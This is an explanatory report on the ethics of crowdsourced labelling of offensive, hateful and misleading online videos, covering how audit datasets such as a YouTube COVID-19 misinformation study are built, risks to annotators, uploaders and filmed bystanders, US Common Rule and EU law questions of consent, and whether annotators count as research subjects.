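# Research ethics of crowdsourced labelling of offensive and misleading online videos

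## How are offensive and false videos labelled, and whom can it harm?

In crowdsourced video labelling, many people watch online videos and sort each one into a category, such as "hateful" or "supports a false claim". Researchers use the labels to measure how much of this material a platform shows its users and to train software that detects it. The people who label the videos are called annotators. Some are students or subject experts, and others are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually pay per task. The requester is the researcher or company that posts and pays for the task, and the uploader is the person or channel that published the video.

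Crowdsourced labelling raises ethical questions about both the people whose videos are labelled and the annotators. Uploaders and the people they film may never learn that a stranger has labelled their video "hate". Annotators spend hours viewing material that many people would click away from.

### From the search box to the dataset

*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) is an audit, a test of a platform from outside, that compared how much COVID-19 misinformation YouTube's search returned in the United States and South Africa. Twelve bots, programs that imitate human users, searched from three cities in each country. For ten days in early 2023, they entered the same 48 queries and saved the top 50 results under each of four sorting filters. This produced about 915,000 search results, containing 10,139 different videos.

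The choice of search terms determines what annotators later have to watch. Jung and colleagues began with eight topics of false claims and 362 already checked videos from PesaCheck, an African fact-checking organisation. They used the videos' tags and text, along with PesaCheck's own keywords, to draw up queries such as "plandemic", "5g conspiracy" and "garlic". Researchers who study hate tend to search for slurs instead. For *HateMM*, Das, Raj and colleagues (2023) searched BitChute, a video site with little moderation, for terms from a list of slurs, and 40% of the videos in their final dataset were hateful. Keyword search is also the most common method in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, most of them text. The method is efficient for researchers, but it exposes annotators to a much higher concentration of harmful material than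 an ordinary viewer would see. For *MetaHarm*, a dataset of harmful YouTube videos, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) also weighted their searches towards recent uploads to catch videos before YouTube removed them.

Researchers then choose whether to download the videos or keep only links and metadata (title, description, tags, transcript). Das and colleagues downloaded theirs and found that a quarter of their roughly 8,000 links no longer worked. In the YouTube audit, annotators worked from links, and 33 of the videos they were supposed to label were unavailable by the time they looked.

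Someone then has to define the labels. In the audit, the first author watched 80 videos and drafted a scale of seven labels. Seven outside researchers then tried the scale on 13 videos and criticised it. Three of the labels record whether a video opposes COVID-19 misinformation, supports it or does neither. The others cover videos about the virus's origins in Wuhan, irrelevant videos, videos in other languages and dead links.

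Jung and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, a 99% approval rate, and full marks on a test that included labelling four videos. For each video, they chose a label and typed a short reason. The final dataset had 3,075 labelled videos. The first author labelled 1,087 alone, and crowdworkers labelled the other 1,988, with three workers per video.

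The three answers for each video are then combined into one label. The audit used a majority vote, in which a video gets the label chosen by more than half of its annotators. This settled 1,899 videos. All three workers disagreed on the remaining 89, so the first author decided. Das and colleagues instead gave each video to two students and called in an expert when they disagreed. For *MexHat*, a dataset of Mexican YouTube clips, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) also used two annotators but kept the harsher of two conflicting labels, so one person's vote is enough for a clip to be labelled hateful.

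Jung and colleagues used the labels to train 62 versions of a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. The best version reached 85% accuracy on videos held back for testing, and the team used it to label the English videos that no human had labelled. They put the labelled data and the classifier online for anyone to reuse. So when two strangers agree on how to label one video, their judgement can affect the labels of thousands of others.

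### Offensive, hateful, misleading

An offensive video is likely to insult or disturb, such as a street interview full of swearing. A hateful video attacks people for belonging to a group, as when someone lays abusive text over a picture of a rabbi. Das and colleagues found images of this kind in their data. A misleading video makes or supports a false claim, whether or not the uploader knows it is false. A video that presents the coronavirus as a deliberately built weapon is misleading even if the speaker is polite.

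Real clips can be hard to classify as hateful or offensive. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante take their definition of hate from the United Nations, which ties it to attacks on people because of who they are, and they call a clip offensive when it is vulgar or violent without an explicit target group. Their example of an offensive clip is an interview about two dolls. The questions are about colour and which doll is "going to rob you", and another annotator might well have heard racism in them. Their example of hate is a comedy sketch in which builders mock a man's shabby house. They read it as possible contempt for the poor, which fits the United Nations definition only through its closing phrase, "other identity factor". There is no agreed definition to settle such cases, and Wang and colleagues found that 23 of their 135 datasets reported no definition at all.

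Misleading videos are difficult to label because a video can report a false claim without making it. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer content in TikTok search, counts a video as misleading only if it presents, promotes or endorses a specific false claim, not if it mentions, questions or corrects one. Jung and colleagues used a similar rule, so they labelled a talk show that ridiculed the theory linking 5G masts to COVID-19 as opposing misinformation. They also did not class videos about the laboratory-leak theory as misleading, because a declassified US intelligence report had judged the theory plausible.

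A single video can fit more than one of these descriptions. The audit's workers had to mark a video as supporting misinformation if it promoted a term like "Kungflu" without critical context, although such a term is more a racist joke than a factual error. Jo and Wojcieszak let annotators select several of six kinds of harm, with false information and hate as separate options. The overlap also affects annotators, because someone who agreed to review doubtful medical claims may not have agreed to watch videos full of slurs.

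### Why a video is harder to label than a text

Labelling hateful videos can expose annotators to hateful material for longer than labelling text posts, which can be read at a glance. Annotators for Das and colleagues had to watch every video to the end, and labelling took them about twice the running time, so they went through much of the footage more than once. Hateful videos lasted 2.56 minutes on average, of which the annotators marked 1.71 minutes, or two thirds, as hateful.

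The same team checked by hand and found that many of the hateful videos contained shouting, which a transcript would not show. Object-detection software found a person in 45% of the hateful videos and 59% of the rest, in a sample of twenty frames per video. Labelling a video therefore often means labelling footage of a recognisable person.

Skimming may spare annotators some of the harmful footage, and Jo and Wojcieszak told their student annotators to skim any video longer than five minutes. But Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, give an example in which no single frame or sentence shows the hate, which builds up over several clips. Someone who skims such a video can miss what makes it hateful, and can still land on its worst moment unprepared. Reading a transcript instead of watching avoids the images. For *RELIANCE* (2026), clinical experts judged TikTok videos about pregnancy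 from transcripts alone. That suits medical advice, where the claim is in the words, but it would fail for the rabbi's picture.

### Who can lose what

Uploaders can lose their reputation. Jo and Wojcieszak print the names of 49 channels that they call potentially harmful, sorted by type of harm. A research assistant compiled the list from sources such as Reddit discussions before anyone labelled the videos. Jo and Wojcieszak also warn that not everything from a harmful channel is harmful, which is a good argument against printing the list. *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026) describes a more careful practice for its dataset of fake short videos, in which the researchers anonymised usernames and left out posts involving private individuals.

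Hiding the uploader's name does little for the person filmed, who may be someone else. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,510 videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai by hand. Every video in the harmful half involved adolescents as subjects or targets, and the largest category in that half was sexual exploitation imagery. A child in such a video may be the victim of the person who posted it. The child loses more privacy and dignity each time the video is copied or viewed, even when the purpose is protection.

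Annotators risk distress, and crowdworkers also risk their income. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) report in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a guide to documenting crowdsourced labelling, that workers often cannot tell beforehand that a job contains disturbing material. They also cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. The requester decides whether the work is good enough, and some platforms let the requester keep rejected work. Rejection can be fair. Jung and colleagues, for example, rejected the work of two people who had submitted identical answers and reasons. But workers who hurry through a video because they find it unbearable also risk having their work rejected.

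Requesters depend on honest labels, because careless ones make a study's results unreliable. Requesters can also be annotators themselves, which is easy to overlook in an ethics statement. The YouTube audit's first author labelled at least 1,361 videos, counting those with tied votes and those in a later check of the classifier, but the four measures to protect annotators in the paper's ethics statement all concern the hired workers.

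The main risk to the video platform is to its reputation. The audit found that 31.55% of top-ten search results supported misinformation, but it was partly intended to embarrass YouTube into acting, so this harm is hardly a wrong done to the company. Platforms also have an interest in controlling copies of what they host. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese medical videos, used material downloaded with permission from YouTube's programme for researchers, which is not the same as permission from the uploaders.

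Researchers who later use the data inherit the decisions of everyone before them. *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments on a Chinese dataset that had shrunk from 1,000 videos to 959 because the site Bilibili had removed some. The experiments also follow the dataset's creators in merging "offensive" and "hateful" into a single class called hate. An uploader whose video the annotators labelled only offensive is therefore classed as hateful in later work. Reuse also exposes new people to the videos. For *HarmVideoBench*, a test of how well AI models understand harmful videos, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) took part of their material from *HateMM* and showed it to new annotators. They told the annotators about the content in advance and allowed them to pause, skip or hand on a disturbing case.

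### Three principles and the duties they bring

The usual American ethical standard for research on people is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. The commission had medical and behavioural experiments in mind. It is debatable whether uploaders or annotators count as research subjects, but the report's three principles are broad enough to apply to both.

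Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and giving extra protection to those who are less able to. This requires informed consent, which the commission divides into information, comprehension and voluntariness. For an annotator, this means learning what the videos contain before accepting the task, understanding that information, and being free to stop. Jung and colleagues write that workers saw a notice about possible misinformation in both the entry test and the task. They also hold that uploaders need not consent because the videos are public.

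Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, increase benefits and limit risks to those the research needs. It also requires them to consider whether a study needs human subjects at all. In practice, researchers must weigh the possible harm of each viewing against its usefulness. In the Japanese study, ten crowdworkers gathered 921 videos by looking for true and false medical advice, and the published analysis used 74. The rest may be useful in later work, but someone had to find and judge them. Annotators can also be harmed if a published label can be traced to them. Jung and colleagues state that their dataset reveals nothing identifiable about annotators, since it contains only final labels.

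Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission concluded that researchers must select subjects fairly, and warned against choosing people merely because they are easy to reach. Much annotation nevertheless relies on such people. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, recruited graduate students from among their own colleagues to label 300 videos. The students knew about the distressing content and consented, worked for about five days each, and received no money. Fair pay is a natural extension of the principle, but the commission's own concern was that excessive pay could lure people into risks they would otherwise refuse. Jung and colleagues report paying the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which they calculated as 24 cents a video.

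## Is the consent of the people in public videos needed?

Jung and colleagues hold that consent is not needed, because the videos are public. In the ethics checklist of their YouTube audit, they add that analysing such data was not human subjects research. The term "human subjects research" comes from the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with people, which covers research that a federal department conducts or supports. The audit received funding from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

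### The Common Rule, step by step

The regulation took its present form in 2017 and 2018, and a further rule in October 2024 made no substantive changes (Federal Register, 2024). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses.

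The term "living individual" excludes uploaders who have died and channels that belong to an organisation, such as a broadcaster. Jung and colleagues could also argue that they collected information about YouTube's ranking, not individuals. But they could only score the ranking by recording whether each video supported a false claim, and when one person talks to the camera throughout a video, that label is information about the speaker. The rule does not count journalism, biography and similar work that focuses directly on specific people as research, so it does not cover a biography of one conspiracy theorist, although it may cover a study that tabulates thousands of them.

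Interaction means communication or interpersonal contact, and intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for the research. The audit's bots only entered search terms and saved the results, so uploaders did not become human subjects through either one.

The remaining question is whether the videos contain identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place", or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay unpublished, as with a medical record. Someone who puts a video on YouTube for anyone to watch can't reasonably expect it to go unobserved or stay unpublished. The uploader's face or channel name may make them easy to identify, but the rule covers identifiable information only if it is also private. Jung and colleagues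 therefore read the regulation correctly for ordinary uploaders.

Their reading is harder to defend for people filmed by someone else. The definition depends on the setting in which the behaviour took place, not on where the footage ended up. A person secretly filmed in a bedroom could reasonably expect not to be recorded, so the footage is arguably private information about them even if many people have since watched it.

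An exemption probably covers this case. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, researchers do not need consent for secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. HHS explains that secondary research means reusing information that someone collected for another purpose. Either way, researchers would not need consent from the person in the bedroom, but the exemption treats the study as human subjects research, whereas Jung and colleagues say that theirs was not human subjects research at all. They do not mention any ethics board ruling on this question.

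The same exemption has a second branch, for researchers who record information in a way that does not readily reveal anyone's identity. They must also promise not to contact or re-identify the subjects, so a researcher who relies on this branch would break its conditions by writing to uploaders to ask permission.

The meaning of "identifiable" may also change. Federal agencies must re-examine the term at least every four years and consider which new techniques can identify people. *TikTok, Do Your Thing* (Gilbert, Wei and Kotut, 2025) mentions two students who identified a stranger in public with smart glasses and facial recognition. Such tools could make almost every clear face in a video dataset identifiable.

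Whether it is right to use public videos without consent remains an open question. In 2013 an advisory committee of the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended treating material that people intentionally post online as public, unless the law, a privacy policy or a site's terms indicate otherwise. It added, however, that people sometimes wrongly believe their posts are private, and that exposure could embarrass or harm them. It suggested that the Belmont principle of beneficence might justify more caution even when a study is exempt. The advice predates the current regulation, but the definition of private information has barely changed since.

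Researchers have often compared the internet to a public park, where they may watch people without asking for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* warns that the line between public and private is much more complex online. People in a park can usually see who is nearby and are observed only while they are there, whereas strangers can search for, copy and label a video years later.

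### The case for going without consent

The practical objection to asking for consent is the number of people involved. Zagovora and Weller (2024), in *Between Flat-Earthers and Fitness Coaches*, studied 35,049 YouTube videos that cite scholarly publications. The videos came from 11,332 channels, and 72% of those channels had posted only one of them. If hateful and misleading videos are spread across channels similarly, researchers would have to write to about one uploader for every three videos. Many would never reply, and researchers could not treat their silence as consent.

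Refusals would also distort the results. If the uploaders of half the misinformation in the audit's top-ten results refused and nobody else did, the measured share of misinformation would fall from 31.55% to about 19%, although YouTube was showing its users the same videos. People who spread hate or sell false cures have the most to lose from scrutiny, so a consent rule would let the people the research most needs to include opt out.

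The public interest in this research weighs against requiring consent. Jung and colleagues found that searches from South Africa returned significantly more misinformation in the top ten results than the same searches from the United States. Viewers did not consent to YouTube's ranking, and those who make health decisions based on these results have a stake in the research.

These are good reasons to collect and label videos without asking for consent, but much weaker reasons to publish a face or a channel name, because the audit's percentages would be the same without those details.

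### The case for asking

People who post in public still have expectations about who will watch and why. Gilbert and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information travels in ways that fit the norms of its original setting. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *I Was Told to Come Back and Share This*, a study of 200 TikTok videos in which people describe coming close to death. They note that uploaders may not imagine researchers in their audience or expect anyone to use the videos for another purpose. This concern applies more strongly to a teenager who posts about self-harm in the hope of finding others like her than to a channel that campaigns against vaccines and wants as many viewers as possible.

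Bystanders have a stronger complaint, since they did not choose to post anything. Gilbert and colleagues studied 60 TikTok videos in which users filmed attractive strangers without their knowledge and asked viewers to find them. Viewers identified 19 of the strangers. A short clip, sometimes with a location, can therefore be enough to identify someone, though the study doesn't give a rate for bystanders in general, because every video in the sample was an attempt to find a person.

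For some people on film, the uploader's consent would not justify using the video. A child in an exploitative video, like some of those in the Chinese dataset described earlier, cannot give valid consent, and an abuser's permission cannot replace it. Researchers with such videos have to ask whether they need the footage at all.

Labels themselves can harm uploaders. Readers may well take "misleading" to mean that the uploader lied. The audit's classifier labelled about 6,600 videos, and at its 15% error rate nearly 1,000 of those labels would be wrong. These errors would include misleading videos that were missed and innocent videos labelled misleading. Majority votes add further errors. Jung and colleagues checked that such errors did not overturn their overall findings, but this does not help an uploader whose video was wrongly labelled.

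Readers can take even an example as an accusation. In an appendix, Jung and colleagues print the titles and YouTube IDs of eight videos from their fact-checking partner, grouped by misinformation topic. One title names a clergyman, and another, "How to Stay Safe and Prevent the Spread of COVID 19", sounds like ordinary health advice. The list includes no verdict on either video, so readers cannot tell whether each one contained a false claim or was merely on the topic.

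### What users expect, and what they have agreed to

Surveys suggest that many users would want to be asked. *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018) reports a survey of 268 Twitter users. Most did not know that researchers use public tweets, and nearly two thirds said that researchers should not be able to do so without permission. Their views also depended on who was doing the research, its topic and how the results would appear. The sample was small, and the survey was about tweets rather than videos. People who upload videos might be more protective, because a video can show their face and home, or less protective, because many of them are trying to build an audience.

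Gilbert and colleagues offer some evidence on video, although they studied comments about filming strangers rather than surveying people about research. Of 1,901 comments, 883 supported the attempts to identify the person filmed and 310 disapproved. The comments were among the most popular under each video, so they mostly reflect people who were enjoying the search. Hardly any came from the strangers themselves, whose opinion matters most.

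Uploaders accept a platform's terms of service, but this may not amount to informed consent, because the terms are hard to read and many people may not read them. Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, examined the terms of 13 platforms and found them hard to read. YouTube's terms are 3,879 words long and TikTok's are 7,398, which would take an average adult about 16 and 31 minutes to read silently. Both require a university-level reader, according to a standard formula that converts sentence and word length into years of US schooling. Kang and McCosker did not test whether users understood the terms, but they cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them, and another 22% said they sometimes do.

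Better-drafted terms of service would solve only part of the consent problem. Terms of service fall short of the Belmont Report's standard of consent because they describe no particular study and users must accept everything or not use the site. And a stranger who appears in someone else's video has not accepted any terms for that video.

### Platform terms and scraping

Relying on the terms is also awkward, since many of them forbid what researchers do. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024) report in *Web Scraping for Research* that most social media companies prohibit scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, without permission. YouTube's terms bar automated access except for public search engines or with YouTube's written permission. They separately bar collecting information that might identify a person, such as usernames and faces. Jung and colleagues took steps to hide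 that their bots were automated, which on its face conflicts with the terms.

Chappa, McCormick and colleagues (2024) did not ask individual uploaders for consent when they compiled *Public Health Advocacy Dataset*, a collection of 5,730 TikTok and YouTube videos about tobacco. They wrote that the platforms' terms allow academic analysis of public content. But they used automated scraping to find the videos, and Brown and colleagues' account makes their defence doubtful, at least for this method of collection.

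A researcher who breaks a platform's terms does not necessarily break the law. According to Brown and colleagues, to win a contract claim in the United States, a platform generally has to show that a valid agreement existed, that the researcher broke it and that the platform suffered damage. In Meta's case against the data company Bright Data, a California court held that Meta's terms did not restrict scraping of pages that anyone could see without logging in. In another case, X failed to show that a non-profit group had harmed it by scraping public posts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, also seems to pose little threat when the pages are open to everyone. Courts may be less tolerant of researchers who get around technical barriers or scrape pages that only some users can see.

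All of these disputes are between platforms and the people who scrape them, so a ruling for the researcher does not settle what the researcher owes the uploader. The 2013 advice to HHS does link a site's terms to privacy, since it would treat data as private if the terms preclude their use for research. But a ban on scraping restricts how researchers collect data, not what they study, so it does not automatically make a public video private.

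Researchers often scrape because official access has become expensive or disappeared. Brown and colleagues put the cost of replacing Twitter's former free academic access at about $500,000 a year, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in August 2024.

### How European law differs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recognisable face or a personal channel name as personal data even when anyone can see it, so a researcher needs a legal basis for using it. Consent is only one of six possible bases, although Kang and McCosker present it as a precondition. A university can often rely instead on a task in the public interest or on its legitimate interests.

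The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, which videos about hate or vaccines often reveal. One exception covers information that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". It applies to an uploader who explains her own politics to the camera, but not to a person whom someone else filmed and posted. The US exemption does not make this distinction. Researchers may instead rely on a separate exception for scientific research, if EU or national law provides for it and they put safeguards in place.

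Researchers who obtain data from a platform must normally also inform the people concerned. If notifying each person would take disproportionate effort, they can skip this but must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. People can ask researchers to erase their data, but researchers may refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research. The GDPR can also apply to researchers outside Europe if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

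The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms, including YouTube and TikTok, to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to public health. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request non-public data. Platforms cannot use their terms of service to avoid these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms prevented eligible researchers from scraping public data.

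The uploader cannot block any of this access. In exchange for it, the researcher accepts duties of security and restraint that the Common Rule does not impose on public videos. A comparison between the United States and South Africa, like the YouTube audit, would qualify only if it also helped explain a risk in the EU.

### What an uploader can undo by deleting a video

Uploaders who had no chance to refuse the use of their videos in research can still delete them. How far deletion limits that use depends on what the researchers have already stored and released.

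| What researchers release | What is lost when the uploader deletes the video | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Video ID and label | Picture, sound, title and channel name | The label, and an ID that may lead to copies elsewhere |
| URL and label | The same, unless the URL contains a username | The label, and sometimes the username |
| Metadata such as title, description and transcript | Picture and sound | The uploader's words and often their name |
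| Stored frames | Sound and movement | Faces, homes and text on the screen |
| Whole video files | Nothing | Everything |

Whether a video's URL reveals more than its ID depends on the platform. A YouTube link contains only the video's ID, but a standard TikTok link also contains the uploader's username, so a list of TikTok links can still identify uploaders after the links stop working.

Chappa and colleagues describe a dataset containing 12.3 gigabytes of video files, along with the original URLs, under a licence that lets others share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes. They write that they left out content that could compromise anyone's privacy or dignity without explicit consent. But once other research groups have copies, an uploader who changes her mind has no practical way to recall them.

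Jo and Wojcieszak stored a thumbnail and 15 randomly chosen frames for each of the 19,422 videos in the labelled part of *MetaHarm*, or about 291,000 frames in total. They present this as an advantage because the dataset remains usable even if the original links stop working. Anyone can download the images, including those that show people's faces, from a server at the University of California, Davis. The full text data, including the transcripts, are available only on request because Jo and Wojcieszak worry about misuse.

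The dataset's title describes its contents as harmful, but its image folders mix frames from harmful videos with frames from 3,980 videos that at least two of the three groups of labellers (students, crowdworkers and an AI model) judged harmless. Jo and Wojcieszak's ethics statement covers consent from annotators and the confidentiality of data sent to the AI model. It does not discuss consent from uploaders or the people they filmed.

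The search terms make this omission more serious. To find videos about physical and sexual harm, Jo and Wojcieszak searched for phrases including "self-cutting", "thinspo" (images that promote extreme thinness) and "upskirt". If the results matched these terms, some frames show people in a crisis that they may later want to erase, others show people filmed without their consent, and deleting the original video helps neither group.

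Researchers have a serious scientific reason to keep copies, because platforms often remove the worst material first, and without a copy nobody can check the label or study what the platform took down. Zagovora and Weller found that 6,396 of their 41,445 videos, about 15%, were no longer available by the time of analysis. Either the platform or the channel could have removed them, and the difference matters a great deal for the uploader's privacy. YouTube often displays the reason on the removed video's page, so researchers could check their links periodically and delete the frames of any video that its uploader had withdrawn. Videos that the platform removed also need care, since the platform may have acted on a complaint from the person filmed. Researchers who need those frames could keep them in a restricted archive, which would still let others verify the labels.

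### A study that asked

Researchers can seek permission for some uses of public videos and not others, as Zhao and colleagues did. They collected 12,097 posts through TikTok's official research channel, narrowed them to 1,017 first-person accounts of near-death experiences and analysed 200 of those. They did not seek consent for the analysis, but they contacted the uploaders and obtained permission to print images from the videos in their paper. They also promised to share the findings with the uploaders.

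The researchers also took precautions for everyone they did not contact. They excluded minors and any reposted videos, so they mostly studied people who had chosen to tell their own story. They stored no usernames or profile pictures, and they paraphrased what people said so that nobody could find the speaker by searching for a quotation. Their ethics board had approved a protocol that ruled out contacting users during the analysis, so the requests for permission were a separate step.

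The uploaders in this study told sympathetic stories to researchers who were not judging them. Someone who posts racist abuse would be less likely to consent, and researchers may have good reason not to reveal themselves to such a person. A study of hateful videos that left out reposts would also miss much of how hate spreads. But the distinction between analysing a video and displaying it still applies to such studies. Researchers can count and label an abusive clip without permission, and blur the faces in any frame they publish.

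## Are annotators research subjects, and what must they agree to?

Uploaders fall outside the Common Rule partly because the audit's bots never communicated with them. Researchers do communicate with annotators, by posting tasks and receiving answers, and the regulation counts this as interaction. Whether annotators are human subjects therefore depends on another part of the definition, which covers only living individuals "about whom" a researcher obtains information.

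### Information about a person and information from a person

An annotator who calls a video hateful is a human subject if that label is information about the annotator, but merely a source if it is information about the video, like a laboratory assistant who reads a thermometer.

A researcher can treat an annotator's answer as information about the video or about the annotator. Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022), in *Deradicalizing YouTube*, asked 151 crowdworkers whether 3,000 Arabic videos incited hatred against religious groups, including Shia and Sunni Muslims, Christians and atheists. Three people judged each video, and the researchers combined their answers into a label and trained a classifier on the labels. If two annotators called a sermon about Shia Muslims hateful and the third did not, the researchers would still be using the third answer as information about the sermon.

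But if the researchers had also asked annotators about their religion, and had found that Sunni annotators were less likely than Shia annotators to call such sermons hateful, the third annotator would be a human subject. He would have watched the same sermon and given the same answer, but his answer would now be evidence of how people of his faith judge attacks on another.

Researchers often have good reason to make the second comparison, because people's backgrounds affect what they find hateful. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recommend that papers on subjective tasks report relevant facts about annotators, such as their age, gender, country of origin and political orientation. Researchers who follow this advice and then compare the labels by group turn their annotators into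 research subjects, so studying hate more carefully can create a need for ethics review.

### Two readings of the rule

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) searched 6,776 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2015 and 2020 to see how often researchers consulted an ethics board about crowdworkers. They found 703 papers that used crowdworkers, of which 122 discussed payment and only 14 (2%) mentioned that an ethics board had reviewed or exempted the work. Some of the other researchers may have consulted a board without mentioning it, but others probably thought they didn't need to, since teaching material from Carnegie Mellon University told NLP students that paid labelling does not require approval.

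Shmueli and colleagues argue that a label can reveal something about the person who chose it. For example, an answer about hate speech may indicate the annotator's politics. Mechanical Turk also automatically gives requesters the time each worker took. It assigns every worker a permanent ID linked to their name, email address and bank account. Shmueli and colleagues consider this ID identifiable private information, so they hold that a researcher who obtains it must at least ask an ethics board for an initial review. They conclude that the status of crowdworkers can be "a gray area", and that some tasks may escape review even though they put workers at risk.

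Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that some crowdworkers are clearly human subjects. In one study, for example, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender. But Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers who only label data are assisting the research team rather than acting as its subjects.

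Kaushik and colleagues mainly argue that a task must have the same status whether a researcher or a crowdworker does it. In the YouTube audit, the first author and the crowdworkers labelled videos on the same scale, so by this reasoning either all of them were human subjects or none were. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that such labellers are not subjects, because researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. They also argue that if supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which they call absurd.

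In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli and colleagues warn that treating all crowdworkers as human subjects could discourage university researchers and give companies an advantage. They do not propose such a rule, although Kaushik and colleagues attribute it to their opponents, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to the ethics of research on language models, describes *Beyond Fair Pay* as supporting it. Shmueli's and Kaushik's teams agree that researchers may not declare their own study exempt, because only the ethics board or an official whom the institution has named can do that.

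The main disagreement is about ordinary labelling. Shmueli and colleagues think that a label or a worker ID may be enough to involve an ethics board, while Kaushik and colleagues look at what the researcher analyses to produce general knowledge. The second reading fits the words "about whom" better, at least for the labels. It fits worker IDs less well, because the definition has a separate branch for researchers who merely obtain identifiable private information. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that requesters collect some data about workers to pay them, but they do not explain why this branch would never apply to those data.

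The symmetry argument shows that the first author and the crowdworkers did the same kind of work, but not that they were equally well protected while doing it. The first author chose the topic, knew what the videos were like and could take a break without asking anyone. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not research subjects can still come to harm, but would leave their protection to labour law and workplace safety rules. However, *Ethics Whitepaper* points out that crowdworkers cannot sue an employer or complain to government agencies, as other workers in many developed countries can. If crowdworkers are not human subjects either, they may lack both workplace and research protections.

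### A gap between two studies

Kaushik and colleagues also found that research can escape review altogether when two teams split the work. The first team collects labels, uses them only to train a classifier, and publishes them with an anonymous code for each worker. It may not need a review because it has not analysed anything about the workers. The second team downloads the data and studies how the workers differ. It may not need a review either, because it has not interacted with anyone and holds no identifiable information. If one team did both, a board would have to review how it treated the workers.

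Several teams released text datasets with anonymous worker codes, and other researchers later used them to train models that predict which worker wrote a given passage. With a video dataset, someone could use the same method to find which annotators tend to excuse attacks on Muslims or gay people.

Kaushik and colleagues want the regulation to require approval for researchers who collect information through interaction and release it, even if someone else does the analysis. One team could still split its own work into two applications, so they also suggest that boards review related studies together. The first proposal would help annotators more, because a board would be involved before anyone had watched the videos. By the time a second team thinks of a new question, it is too late to give the annotators a warning or a way to stop.

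### What conferences now ask

The three conferences that Shmueli and colleagues studied belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022. McKee (2023) notes in *Human Participants in AI Research* that the checklist treats annotators such as crowdworkers as distinct from human subjects. McKee would rather include them, because the resulting oversight could protect their wellbeing.

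NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, groups crowdsourcing with human-subjects research. Authors print its checklist with their papers, as in *ARA* (2026). One question covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks and whether they obtained ethics approval. Authors can answer "not applicable" only if they used neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. Someone who hires crowdworkers to label hateful videos therefore has to answer the question even if an ethics board has decided that the workers are not subjects. This is the better approach, since disclosure doesn't depend on whether the labels count as information "about" the workers.

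Later counts do not show whether such checklists have led more researchers to consult a board. McKee used a language model to find papers at two AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023), that had collected original data from people. Of these papers, 25.8% reported an ethics review and 17.5% reported consent. The share reporting a review was 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI. These figures are well above the earlier 2%, but they come from different conferences and include experiments in which people were plainly the object of study.

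Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 1,603 papers from ACL conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025, also with help from a language model. They found that authors had been reporting more about their annotators each year before the checklist, and that progress slowed after 2022. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement when the checklist was introduced. Their 26 categories include pay and training but not ethics review, so their results can't be used to update the count of 14 papers in 703.

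### What ethics boards decided about videos

Ethics boards have reached different decisions about similar work. Albadi and colleagues report that their institution's board required no review, although the annotators might see hateful, violent or radical videos. Papadamou obtained approval from a national ethics committee to crowdsource labels for pseudoscientific videos for a doctoral thesis in Cyprus, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021). Jo and Wojcieszak's university board approved *MetaHarm*, and both the students and the crowdworkers gave informed consent after reading a text that named the risks.

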